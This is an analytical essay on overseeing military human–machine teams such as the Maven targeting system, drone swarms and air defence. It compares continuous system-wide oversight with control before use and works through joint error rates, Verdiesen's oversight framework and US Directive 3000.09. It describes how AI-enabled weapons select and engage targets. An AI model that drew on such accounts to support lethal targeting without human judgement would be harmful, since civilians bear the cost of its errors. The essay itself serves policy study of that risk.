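# Continuous Oversight of Human–Machine Teams in Military AI

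## What military human–machine teams are and what overseeing them means

A military human–machine team is a set of people and AI systems that share a task, so that the result depends on both and on how they interact. An analyst who checks targets that software has picked out of drone video is part of such a team, as is a pilot who directs several drones at once. The relevant measure is joint performance, meaning how well the whole team does its task, which can differ considerably from the machine's accuracy or the person's skill alone. Joint performance can also change after the system has passed its tests, for example because the weather changes, the enemy adapts, the vendor updates the software, or the operators get used to trusting the system. Engineers call such a change drift when it makes earlier test results a poor guide to present performance. People disagree about who should watch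 for drift and what power they should have to act on what they see.

Armed forces have practical reasons for wanting human–machine teams. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology office, starts with Ukraine's drone losses, reportedly more than 10,000 a month. Armies that expect such attrition want large numbers of cheap robots. A few operators cannot steer them all by hand, so the machines need more autonomy. But the AI of early 2024 was still brittle, prone to surprising failures and open to spoofing, and commanders were reluctant to field weapons whose behaviour they could not predict, so people were still needed alongside the machines.

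### Four teams

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. A prominent military example is the Maven Smart System, which the US armed forces use for intelligence and targeting. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and the analyst is responsible for checking the labels. In the same program, a user can then select a target, compare available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds that strike requests go to the chain of command for approval, so the team extends beyond the analyst. It also reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20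 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000.

Maven has spread quickly. CSIS says it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, and Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported in October that the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands. It is harder to establish whether analysts' judgement has kept pace. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover only speed and staffing. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the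 casualty-recording group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm. Neither establishes how well the present system performs, because the targeter's story is one person's experience and the Somalia finding concerns early experiments. The most useful figure would be the joint error rate, the share of the team's final decisions that are wrong after the person has accepted or overridden the machine's output.

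With drones, too, the attraction is needing fewer people. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Software from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer lets one operator run a scout drone and two bombers. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, includes an officer's account of a common mission. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The scout maps a route, and the drones' software determines when to release the bombs and from which drone. The mission takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. In The Straits Times' description of Swarmer's set-up, the operator uses the scout to find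 the target, and the bombers then engage it automatically. The difference matters for oversight, because only in The Straits Times' version has a person clearly picked out the target before the attack. With Pasika, a rival Ukrainian product, the drones orbit over an area until the operator tells them to strike targets that he has identified.

It remains uncertain how common any of this is. The London defence institute RUSI cautions in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Janes (2026) reports a live-fire test in Florida in January in which one operator commanded three drones against three separate targets, but the account comes from Auterion, which makes the software. The Pentagon is nonetheless pursuing its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme to put unmanned vehicles of different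 makes, across multiple domains, under a single operator (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

The crew of an automated air-defence weapon has little to do for most of a shift but must act very quickly when something happens. The standard example is the US Patriot missile system, whose radar and software track objects in the air while operators supervise from consoles. Patriot has a history of firing on friendly forces and of showing "ghost targets" that did not exist. According to *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), the US Army admitted after an investigation that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and "operators commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks". The first two findings concern the organisation around the weapon rather than its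 users.

The fourth kind of team, still largely hypothetical, uses a brain–computer interface to pick up a soldier's neural signals and a computer to translate them into commands. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, describes two ways a soldier might use such an interface to fire a machine gun on a remote vehicle. In Mode A, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target and imagines pushing a button with his right hand; the computer recognises the signal and fires. In Mode B, the soldier sees a rapid stream of images, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. His brain reacts to a target some 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it, before he is aware of reacting, and that reaction fires the gun. He can withdraw from the link at any point, but he does not decide on the individual shot. Koecke argues that in both modes the soldier becomes part of the weapon, so the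 Article 36 review (the legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions) would have to cover soldier and machine together. A simpler link might use sensors on the body to pass signs of fatigue or stress to the machine.

### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers usually sort these arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) points out that the operator may then have only a time-limited veto. Maven, Pasika and Koecke's Mode A put the person in the loop, while an air-defence battery in automatic operation puts its crew on the loop. Mode B fits neither label well, because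 a human brain supplies the signal for every shot but the soldier's only conscious choice is whether to stay connected.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Bode uses the term only for weapons with nobody in or on the loop, but the definition also covers a weapon that fires unless its crew stops it. It arguably covers the three-drone mission too, as the Ukrainian officer describes it, within the zone the operator has set.

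These labels specify who has formal authority but not how much the person contributes, and Bode warns that the human in the loop can turn out to have only a nominal role. Critics who want more than formal authority call for meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. A NATO working group tried to define the conditions for such control, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reproduces them: the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, a sufficient grasp of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. An analyst who clicks "accept" without knowing why a box has appeared is in the loop but probably fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

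### Supervision, teaming and the quarrel over a word

Supervisory control is the older model of how people and machines should divide work. In engineer Thomas Sheridan's version, a person sets goals from time to time, a computer pursues them through its own continuous cycle of sensing and acting, and the person watches and intervenes. Tsamados and colleagues list the supervisor's five jobs: plan the task, program the computer, monitor it, intervene when it finishes or runs into trouble, and learn from the experience. The model assumes a fairly fixed split of tasks and offers no good way to hand them back and forth when something unforeseen happens.

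In human–machine teaming, tasks and initiative are meant to pass both ways, and the division of work can change during a task. NASA researchers cited by the National Academies give three requirements: two-way communication about goals and reasons, openness about what the automation is doing and why, and an interface that lets the operator reassign functions during the work. The human stays in charge. By these requirements, a Maven analyst who approves yellow boxes is supervising the system rather than teaming with it. The language-model assistants that CSIS describes, which answer an analyst's questions and can propose courses of action, are closer to teaming.

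Some writers question the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom the National Academies quote, doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate and fears that the image will mislead users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals. Ladetto, in his preface to the study by Rickli and colleagues, wonders whether "interaction" or "use" would be more honest, since solidarity is part of what people usually mean by a team.

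The Academies' committee concedes that current AI falls well short of an effective teammate, but it keeps the word because it defines a team member by its role in the task. A soldier depends on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not team members because they have no interdependent role. Military dogs do have one, so a team member need not be human. Calling something a teammate also does not make it equal to a person in authority or responsibility. Bode argues that the picture of a human master with a machine tool is misleading, because the capacity to decide and act emerges from the interaction of the two.

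Shneiderman's worry about misled users is a good reason for caution in training and marketing. For oversight, though, the relevant part of the committee's case is interdependence, which holds whatever the human–machine pair is called. If the analyst's decisions depend on which boxes appear, testing only the software or only the analyst will miss something.

### Control, monitoring and oversight

Writers on AI governance use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" loosely, often interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) borrows a definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Monitoring is only the collecting and reading of signs of how a system and its users are performing while the system is in use. Oversight is monitoring combined with the authority and means to correct,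 restrict or stop what is being monitored. A headquarters that logs how often its analysts accept Maven's labels is monitoring. If it can also switch off the labelling model, or take a unit off the system for retraining, it has oversight.

Manheim and Homewood themselves distinguish control from oversight differently. They place control before or during operation, and treat oversight as either a review after the fact or a matter of policy and governance. Some of this difference is only vocabulary, and they agree that oversight can prevent a failure only if some means of control is available.

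They also use a factory example to show that a person's role in oversight depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An automated production line with a human quality inspector can count as a machine and its overseer, or as one system that includes a person. Similarly, a Maven analyst is a safeguard if the system is only the software, but a component whose lapses somebody else needs to watch for if the system includes both. Continuous system-wide oversight covers the whole human–machine system, including its users, data and command chain, throughout its use.

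### Before, during and after use

People can exercise control before, during and after a system's use. Tsamados and colleagues take this division from the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a scheme for autonomous weapons. Before use, people design and test the system, review its legality and set its operating envelope, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions within which it has passed tests and has authority to act. During use, they monitor and intervene. After use, they compare the team's decisions with what was actually true (the ground truth), such as whether the truck in the yellow box really was a missile launcher. Of Sheridan's five jobs, planning and programming happen before use, monitoring and intervening during use, and learning after use.

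The boundaries between "before" and "after" are clear enough for a missile, but they blur for software that runs for months. Manheim and Homewood note that "after" then means reviewing past decisions while the system continues to make new ones. The "before" stage also recurs with every update. Maven's developers worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production. Probasco reports that soldiers involved in that work noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, an example of drift. They told the developers directly and got a better version.

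### The monitoring problem

As a machine does more alone, the person overseeing it has less to do, but more depends on that person noticing the rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An operator who seldom has to act loses practice and becomes less sensitive to warning signs, then has to take over when something goes wrong, perhaps without knowing what state the system is in. A long run of good results also encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Tsamados and colleagues describe how organisations can make these problems worse when they see that the operator could not step in effectively and conclude that they need more automation.

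A human–machine team can make more errors after its machine improves if the operator then catches a smaller share of the machine's errors. The team's error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the operator notices and corrects (the catch rate), and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. In an invented example where *f* is zero, a machine errs 10% of the time and the operator catches 80% of its errors, so the team is wrong 2% of the time. If a better machine errs only 4% of the time, but the operator, with less to correct, catches just 40% of its errors, the team is wrong 2.4% of the time, even though the machine's error rate has fallen by more than half.

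There are three competing positions on where to put the safeguards. Under the first, people oversee the whole system continuously. Under the second, they exercise control before use, through design, testing, legal review and tight limits on operating conditions. Under the third, a human must exercise judgement in each attack. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether people can monitor machines well, whether anyone can measure the team's performance in the field, whether anyone can intervene soon enough, and whether any institution actually carries out the oversight.

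## The case for overseeing the whole team throughout its use

The argument for continuous system-wide oversight starts from interdependence. If the result depends on people and machines together, nobody can vouch for it by checking either one alone, or by checking both once. Different writers supply different steps of the argument, which put together runs:

1. Joint performance is a property of the team.
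2. Joint performance changes while the team is in use, sometimes for the worse.
3. Approval before use cannot foresee those changes well enough to guard against them.
4. Armed forces should not keep using a team whose errors can kill without knowing roughly how often it errs.
5. So someone must watch the team, with power to act, for as long as it operates.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

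A test of the machine alone would miss a fall in the share of its errors that operators catch. In a hypothetical example, a targeting team makes 10,000 decisions. With a machine error rate *e* of 5% and a wrong-override rate *f* of 1%, the machine is wrong 500 times and the operators wrongly override 95 of its 9,500 correct outputs. If the catch rate *c* is 80%, 100 of the machine's errors get through, so the team is wrong 195 times. The joint error rate, *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, is then 1.95%. If the catch rate falls to 30%, 350 errors get through and the joint error rate rises to 4.45%.

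The machine has not changed, so a new test of the software would again give 5%. The operators' logs might look encouraging, because overrides have fallen from 495 to 245, as one would expect if the machine had improved. Ruling out improvement requires ground truth, which is often hard to get in the field.

With these numbers, the operators improve on the machine only while they catch more than 19% of its errors. If they catch fewer, they introduce more errors by changing correct outputs than they fix.

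Declines in the machine and its operators can also compound each other. Suppose the machine's error rate doubles to 10%. If operators still catch 80% of errors, the joint error rate rises by 0.95 percentage points, from 1.95% to 2.9%. The earlier fall in the catch rate, on its own, added 2.5 points. When both happen together, the joint error rate rises by 5.95 points to 7.9%, whereas the two separate rises add up to only 3.45 points. If one office tests the software and another certifies the operators, an armed force could find each decline tolerable and miss their combined effect.

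The formula is crude because it counts a missed rocket launcher and a strike on a civilian truck as one error each. It also treats the catch rate as constant, though the same analyst will probably catch fewer errors at a hundred labels an hour than at ten. These simplifications don't justify testing the parts separately, because evaluators need to know the workload if the catch rate depends on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports a consensus among specialists in fitting systems to their users on the need to consider context of use. That context includes the users, the division of work between people and machines, the range of situations that can arise and the surrounding organisation.

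### What changes after approval

Bad weather can raise the machine's error rate, as soldiers working on Maven noticed. So can an enemy who learns what the software looks for and builds decoys or hides real targets. A competent enemy will also prefer tricks that fool the operator, so the enemy's adaptation may raise *e* and lower *c* at once.

The people on the team change too. Automation bias can grow and skills can fade, but experience can also help. After some months, an analyst may know that the software confuses two kinds of truck and check carefully whenever either appears. A software update can then make that knowledge useless, because the new model makes different mistakes. Even a better model can therefore leave the team worse off until its users learn the new weaknesses.

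The evidence from Maven is anecdotal, so it's unclear how large these effects are in military practice. But the case for continuous oversight holds as long as worryingly large changes are plausible and nobody knows in advance when they will happen or in which direction, and both seem hard to deny.

*Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that risk comes mainly from weakening human engagement, not simply from increasing autonomy. It proposes a command model called SYNTHComm, in which operators continually shape the system's outputs by interpreting them and intervening, while the AI works within set constraints.

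This does not always hold. If a machine errs 1% of the time and its operator never intervenes, the joint error rate is 1%, which is better than the attentive team's 1.95% in the example above. The danger of weak engagement is proportional to the machine's error rate, which can also change.

### What approval can and cannot foresee

A reviewer can foresee, for example, that people will come to trust a reliable machine, and can require training to counter this. But the reviewer cannot know how far the catch rate will fall in a particular unit, or what the enemy will have tried by then. To reveal habituation, a trial would have to run for months under ordinary conditions, with participants who had mostly forgotten it was a trial. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, so a new version might well arrive before such a trial finished.

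Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that the difficulty with decision-support systems lies more in how people use them in the joint targeting cycle (the military's procedure for choosing and striking targets) than in their design or initial assessment. These systems can generate vast amounts of targeting data, which changes the speed and scale at which people have to apply the law of war. A reviewer could find nothing unlawful in the software and still know little about how a targeting cell would handle several hundred candidate targets a day.

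Approval may also miss things that it could check. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) takes a hypothetical targeting programme through the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. The Pentagon has extensive guidance on responsible AI, but the pathway has no fixed mechanism for verifying, before a programme moves from planning to execution, that the system technically allows meaningful human oversight. This gap gives only limited support to continuous oversight, because someone who favours control before use would also recommend adding the missing check. The analysis also concerns written rules, and a careful programme manager could carry out the check without being required to.

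### What the duty to watch involves

Whoever watches needs the authority to narrow the operating envelope, roll back an update, retrain a crew or withdraw the system.

Overseeing a team "for as long as it operates" is less demanding than it sounds, at least for slow changes, because the checks need not be constant. If habituation builds up over weeks, a monthly check might catch it. A software update, however, calls for a check before the team relies on the new version.

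The argument assumes that somebody can detect a harmful change and act on it before it does too much damage. If nobody can, the duty to watch achieves little, even if every numbered step is correct.

### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

Ilse Verdiesen, whose doctoral research was supported by the Royal Netherlands Army, developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum to identify every place where control over an autonomous weapon could be exercised, and so find where it is missing. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) bases the framework on accountability, which she treats as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, parliament or audit office, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

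The framework has three layers. The technical layer is the weapon, with its inputs, internal feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer contains the people who operate it, who need to understand what it can do, follow what it is doing and account for what it did. The governance layer contains the institutions that supervise them. Each layer is divided into the periods before, during and after deployment, giving a table of nine cells. The cells list instruments that the Netherlands already uses for conventional weapons.

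| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mission mandate | Targeting process, run by the military | Evaluation sent to parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control to a weapon's release | After-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
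| Technical | Weapon control status, which sets how tightly the weapon is held | In-flight guidance, for some missiles | Battle damage assessment |

The cells depend on each other. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit the weapon control status. After an attack, information should travel the other way, from damage assessment to after-action report to political review.

The main gap in oversight is in the governance layer during deployment. Verdiesen found no process in the academic literature for overseeing this layer at this stage. Military practice has one, the targeting process, but the armed forces run it themselves and no independent institution monitors it. Personnel who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only later. The gap also weakens that later review, because if nobody independent observed the deployment, a forum has no separate way to confirm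 that the conduct described to it occurred.

Verdiesen finds another gap among the operators of fully autonomous weapons, who cannot control a weapon's specific actions after launch. This gap follows largely from her definition of such weapons as ones that nobody can stop once launched. The problem of the missing institution doesn't depend on that definition, and it would matter just as much for Maven, where an analyst can reject any label but may have stopped doing so.

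Lessons from the review of one mission also often don't reach the people who write the mandate for the next, because the review is national and the mandate comes from the UN or NATO. Verdiesen reports that feedback works better at lower levels, where the armed forces control both the reviews and the instructions they inform and can, for example, change the rules of engagement in response to after-action reports.

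Verdiesen argues for independent oversight because people should have to account for themselves to somebody outside their own organisation. There is also a practical reason, since a commander who needs targets quickly bears most of the burden of slowing the system down. On the other hand, an outside body would need access to secret operations and enough expertise to interpret them, and an internal safety office might do the job better. The framework can't settle this because it only identifies where a control is missing, based on a literature review and one country's practice, and offers no evidence on how many errors an independent overseer would prevent. Tsamados and colleagues notice the same empty cell in the original framework and suggest that continuous auditing of AI could now help fill it.

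### The Glass Box approach

Verdiesen addresses the two gaps during deployment with the Glass Box approach, which Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed in 2019. Despite the name, it treats the machine as a black box and checks only its inputs and outputs. Verdiesen adopts it because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and because the people who have to respond to the results may not have the training to inspect that software.

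The work has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn values into norms that can be checked by observation, and in the observation stage, they check behaviour against those norms. For example, lawfulness might be the value behind the norm that a surveillance drone must not cross a restricted operating zone, an area closed to it for that mission. During interpretation, the people responsible decide that staying out of the zone counts as part of flying lawfully in this context. They then turn the norm into technical requirements, such as the ability to plot waypoints by GPS, and supply the zone's coordinates.

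In the observation stage, somebody compares the drone's path with those coordinates. If the path crosses the zone, the violation goes into the debrief report. A review follows, and its findings should change the norms or requirements before the next deployment. Some checks are simple enough to automate, such as a flag when a drone leaves its planned route. Others take so long that an organisation might run them only at random intervals, accepting less reliable observation in return for speed.

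Verdiesen's version is useful for overseeing a team because it applies norms to operators as well as machines. Her examples include safety checks before the flight, authorisation, and human review of the data afterwards. A targeting cell could have a similar norm requiring analysts to open the source video before they approve a label. Without norms for operators, the approach would miss the fall in the catch rate from 80% to 30%, because the machine's behaviour would not have changed.

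A hypothetical case in the thesis shows how a requirement can be mistranslated into technical terms. An autonomous weapon protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives, and it may engage only when it is 99% confident that it has identified members of an opposing group. It detects three people behind a rock and fires. Reviewers later find that its confidence levels were 100%, 100% and 97%. The software had applied the threshold to the group's average, which was exactly 99%, instead of to each person. An auditing committee traces the fault to the technical requirement, and the review process uses the finding to improve the next deployment, but the finding comes too late to prevent this attack.

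There is little evidence that the approach works. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) claims to show that its framework is enforceable in the real case of military surveillance drones. The demonstration in Verdiesen's thesis is a computer simulation of the paperwork and checks before and after a flight. Verdiesen calls it a toy example and recommends that independent researchers evaluate it with military experts. The simulation also starts from existing Dutch operational norms, so it doesn't test how values are turned into norms.

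Verdiesen's model has no monitoring in flight. It assumes that communication may be impossible because the link fails, the enemy interferes electronically or the operator is unprepared. The approach is supposed to fill the oversight gap during deployment, but in the simulation the drone flies unobserved and a person evaluates its path afterwards. This seems acceptable for finding a fault that recurs across many flights, but it provides no way to stop the flight on which the fault first appears.

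### Human agency across the life cycle

Verdiesen's framework is mainly about who must answer to whom, while research on human agency concerns what the people in the team can still do. Bode (2026), speaking at a UN exchange on military AI, defines human agency as the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes. She calls it an under-recognised dimension of human judgement and control, and stresses that the relationship between people and AI systems is two-sided. In a targeting cell, for instance, analysts' corrections may improve the model, while the model's bounding boxes influence where they look.

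In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues follow concerns about agency across the whole life cycle, from development to use. An overseer would need similar reach, because a low catch rate during use may result from an interface that makes approving quicker than rejecting, a training course that contained hardly any machine errors, or a headquarters that rewards speed. An overseer with power only over the analysts could order them to concentrate harder, but that probably wouldn't help for long.

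Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) describes the life cycle as a recursive process in which people keep revisiting choices made at earlier stages. It argues that many of the most significant risks come from interactions between technology, people and institutions, so questions of accountability, bias and human judgement arise in every phase. This description fits frequently updated software better than it fits a missile, whose design may stay fixed for years and whose firing takes seconds.

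An obvious weakness of a life-cycle account is that it can make everybody partly responsible. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) addresses its best practices to policymakers, developers and users of AI systems. All of them have a part to play, but INSS counts diffuse responsibility, along with passive oversight, among the most dangerous conditions. A developer can assume that training will handle a confusing display, while the trainer assumes that the developer will fix it. The life-cycle account therefore needs something like Verdiesen's governance layer, with a named body that can trace a problem to its source and require a change there.

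### Operators who watch for systemic failure

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, proposes that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, instead of acting as last-minute checks on individual targeting decisions. They would step in when they saw such a sign, such as a pattern of engagements that drifts from what the system's designers expected.

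In Santoro's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, with little other information, and a white van now appears. The operator has the same weak signals as the machine, less capacity to process them, and perhaps a few seconds to decide. Santoro doubts that an override is a reliable safeguard under those conditions. He thinks the balance between missing a real threat and attacking an innocent vehicle should be set beforehand, in doctrine and design, with operators monitoring the result.

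Santoro partly sides with those who favour control before use, since he treats design as the main place for human judgement. But he also calls design-level control and operational monitoring complementary, and his monitors would look for the kind of change that people can't foresee at approval.

Whether Santoro's division of labour would reduce errors depends on numbers he doesn't give. In the example with a 5% machine error rate, operators who catch 80% of errors prevent 400 wrong decisions and cause 95. Telling them to leave individual decisions alone would raise the joint error rate from 1.95% to 5%, unless the monitoring prevented enough errors to make up the difference. If time pressure has pushed the catch rate below 19%, he is right that their overrides do more harm than good. His proposal may well reduce errors in high-speed air defence but increase them when an analyst has an hour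 to examine a building.

Watching for patterns can't protect the people hit in the first few wrongful strikes, because a pattern takes several engagements to appear. The monitors can also become complacent. Santoro gives them technological assistance but doesn't say who would watch them, whereas system-wide oversight requires somebody else to watch them too.

### Is ordinary maintenance enough?

A sceptic can reply that every weapon changes in use. Gun barrels wear out, radars need recalibration and crews lose skills. Armed forces deal with this through inspection, repair and regular requalification, and nobody calls for a new institution to oversee artillery. On this view, AI systems may need more frequent checks, but armed forces can provide them by adjusting the maintenance schedule.

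The sceptic is partly right. Ordinary procedures may be enough if a system's software is stable, its environment changes slowly and its crew regularly requalifies on the real equipment. Verdiesen's finding that the armed forces learn from after-action reports at the lower levels also supports the sceptic's view.

Maintenance usually restores a component to a known standard, but a team can fail even when every component meets its standard. In the worked example, the software performs exactly as it did on the day of approval, and the analysts might still pass their annual test, because people tend to check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Yet the joint error rate has more than doubled. Similarly, when the enemy adapts by finding a better decoy, there is nothing to repair.

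The sceptic could widen "maintenance" to include regular checks of joint performance, with authority to suspend the team if it does badly. That would remove most of the disagreement, because such checks amount to continuous system-wide oversight. The two sides could still disagree about whether the people doing the checks should be independent of the unit, and about how much checking each system needs. The second question probably has no general answer, because a targeting system with frequent updates and hundreds of users needs much more checking than a sensor that has behaved the same way for a decade.

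### Would monitoring data help the enemy?

An enemy who stole good monitoring data would learn where the software fails, which units have stopped checking it and what kinds of decoy get through. Live monitoring also adds a radio link that the enemy can jam or use to locate the sender. The enemy might also feed in false signs of failure so that the overseers withdraw a system that was working well. People who favour oversight take at least part of this problem seriously. Verdiesen, for example, assumes that communication in flight may be impossible.

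Monitoring data can be collected after a mission. A surveillance drone can store its flight path and transfer it after landing, as in Verdiesen's simulation. A system like Maven runs on networks that already carry sensitive targeting data, so a log of approvals and overrides adds to an existing security problem. The Glass Box approach may help a little, because it doesn't require access to the software's internal workings. The overseers could also restrict summaries of weak points to fewer people than the raw logs. An armed force that keeps no records still has these weaknesses, and an enemy may discover them by experiment before the force's own commanders do.

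This reply works much better for headquarters software and reusable drones than for cheap attack drones. A drone that destroys itself on impact can't bring back a log, and heavy jamming may prevent it from sending one. Its overseers could still examine later footage of the target, compare results across many launches and change the next batch. But they could not oversee the drone during its flight, and would have to rely on the limits they had set before launch.

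## The case for placing human control before use

A cheap attack drone that flies beyond radio contact poses a problem for supporters of continuous oversight, but people who place human control before use see it as a fairly typical weapon. Armies control artillery shells, which nobody supervises in flight, by designing and testing them, deciding which kinds are lawful, choosing where to aim them and authorising someone to fire. On this view, AI weapons need the same controls, applied with more care.

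Supporters of placing human control before use argue that constant supervision is often impossible because the enemy jams the link or the engagement lasts only seconds. They also think it can do harm, because transmissions can reveal the sender's position or rushed operators can overrule correct decisions. They would rather have people make the important choices days or months earlier, when they have time, advice and test results.

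### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known policy of this kind is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office revised it, tried to correct common misreadings of the directive in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by War on the Rocks in 2025.

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be evaluated to show that it works as intended and seldom fails. (Today's precision-guided munitions count as semi-autonomous.) Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. They use a checklist drawn from existing rules, with items such as whether forces can use the weapon in compliance with the law of war. Non-lethal systems and weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from these extra reviews.

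The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research, experiments or prototypes. It also doesn't require a human "in the loop", a phrase Horowitz says the drafters left out on purpose. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which he interprets as an informed human decision before anyone uses force. The word "appropriate" lets officials adjust the requirement to the weapon, but it also makes the requirement hard to fail.

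Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. The commander exercises judgement in authorising the gun's use, and the operator does so again in switching it to automatic. Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision in an area without communications. A commander authorises the attack, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz argues that people make the same decision when they fire today's radar-guided missiles, and that the imagined missile differs only in having a smarter seeker.

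He is right about who is responsible, but the comparison is weaker on how much the person knows when firing. A pilot who fires at an aircraft he has already located has a good idea of what the missile will hit. If the new seeker can choose among several aircraft after launch, the pilot's decision to fire can lead to more outcomes, and he has to rely on the tests to predict most of them.

The directive may be about to change. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. Horowitz says directives normally come up for review every ten years. The update is supposed to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It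 appears that no new text was public by early December 2026, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it.

Outsiders disagree about how much the rules will or should change. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal summary, raises the possibility of a radical change in the American approach. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the directive's definitions need only an update.

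### The wider loop

Horowitz would stop describing humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop for autonomous weapons, because these terms suggest a continuous tactical supervision that even conventional weapons don't receive. Others keep the word "loop" but extend it to include the planning of the attack, in which people choose and check the target, estimate the harm to civilians, select a weapon, set where and when it may act, and authorise its use. In their view, people who do this properly have controlled the attack even though nobody can intervene after launch.

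A planned strike on a building is a good example of human control before use. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that analysts and weapons specialists typically prepare such missions days or weeks ahead. A senior official consults lawyers and approves the target. The pilot's main job is to get the bomb to the right point in the sky, under stress and with a heavy workload. He can call off the attack if he sees civilians, but Cummings doubts he is well placed to judge. For these targets, she thinks human control is most meaningful at final approval. A Tomahawk cruise missile launched from more than 1,000 miles away can then do the pilot's job.

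One of Cummings's own examples shows how planning can fail. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers didn't notice. Cummings points out that responsibility for such a mistake is clear. But the people later in the chain had little chance of correcting it, and a more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy.

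A plan can also go out of date. If a building is approved as a target on Monday, a family may have taken shelter in it by Thursday. The longer the gap between approval and attack, the more the wider loop needs a late check by a person or a machine.

### Certifying the weapon

Cummings thinks "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. At the strategic layer, a person certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it is. At the design layer, engineers and the armed forces have to show that the weapon is more likely than a human to find and engage that target successfully.

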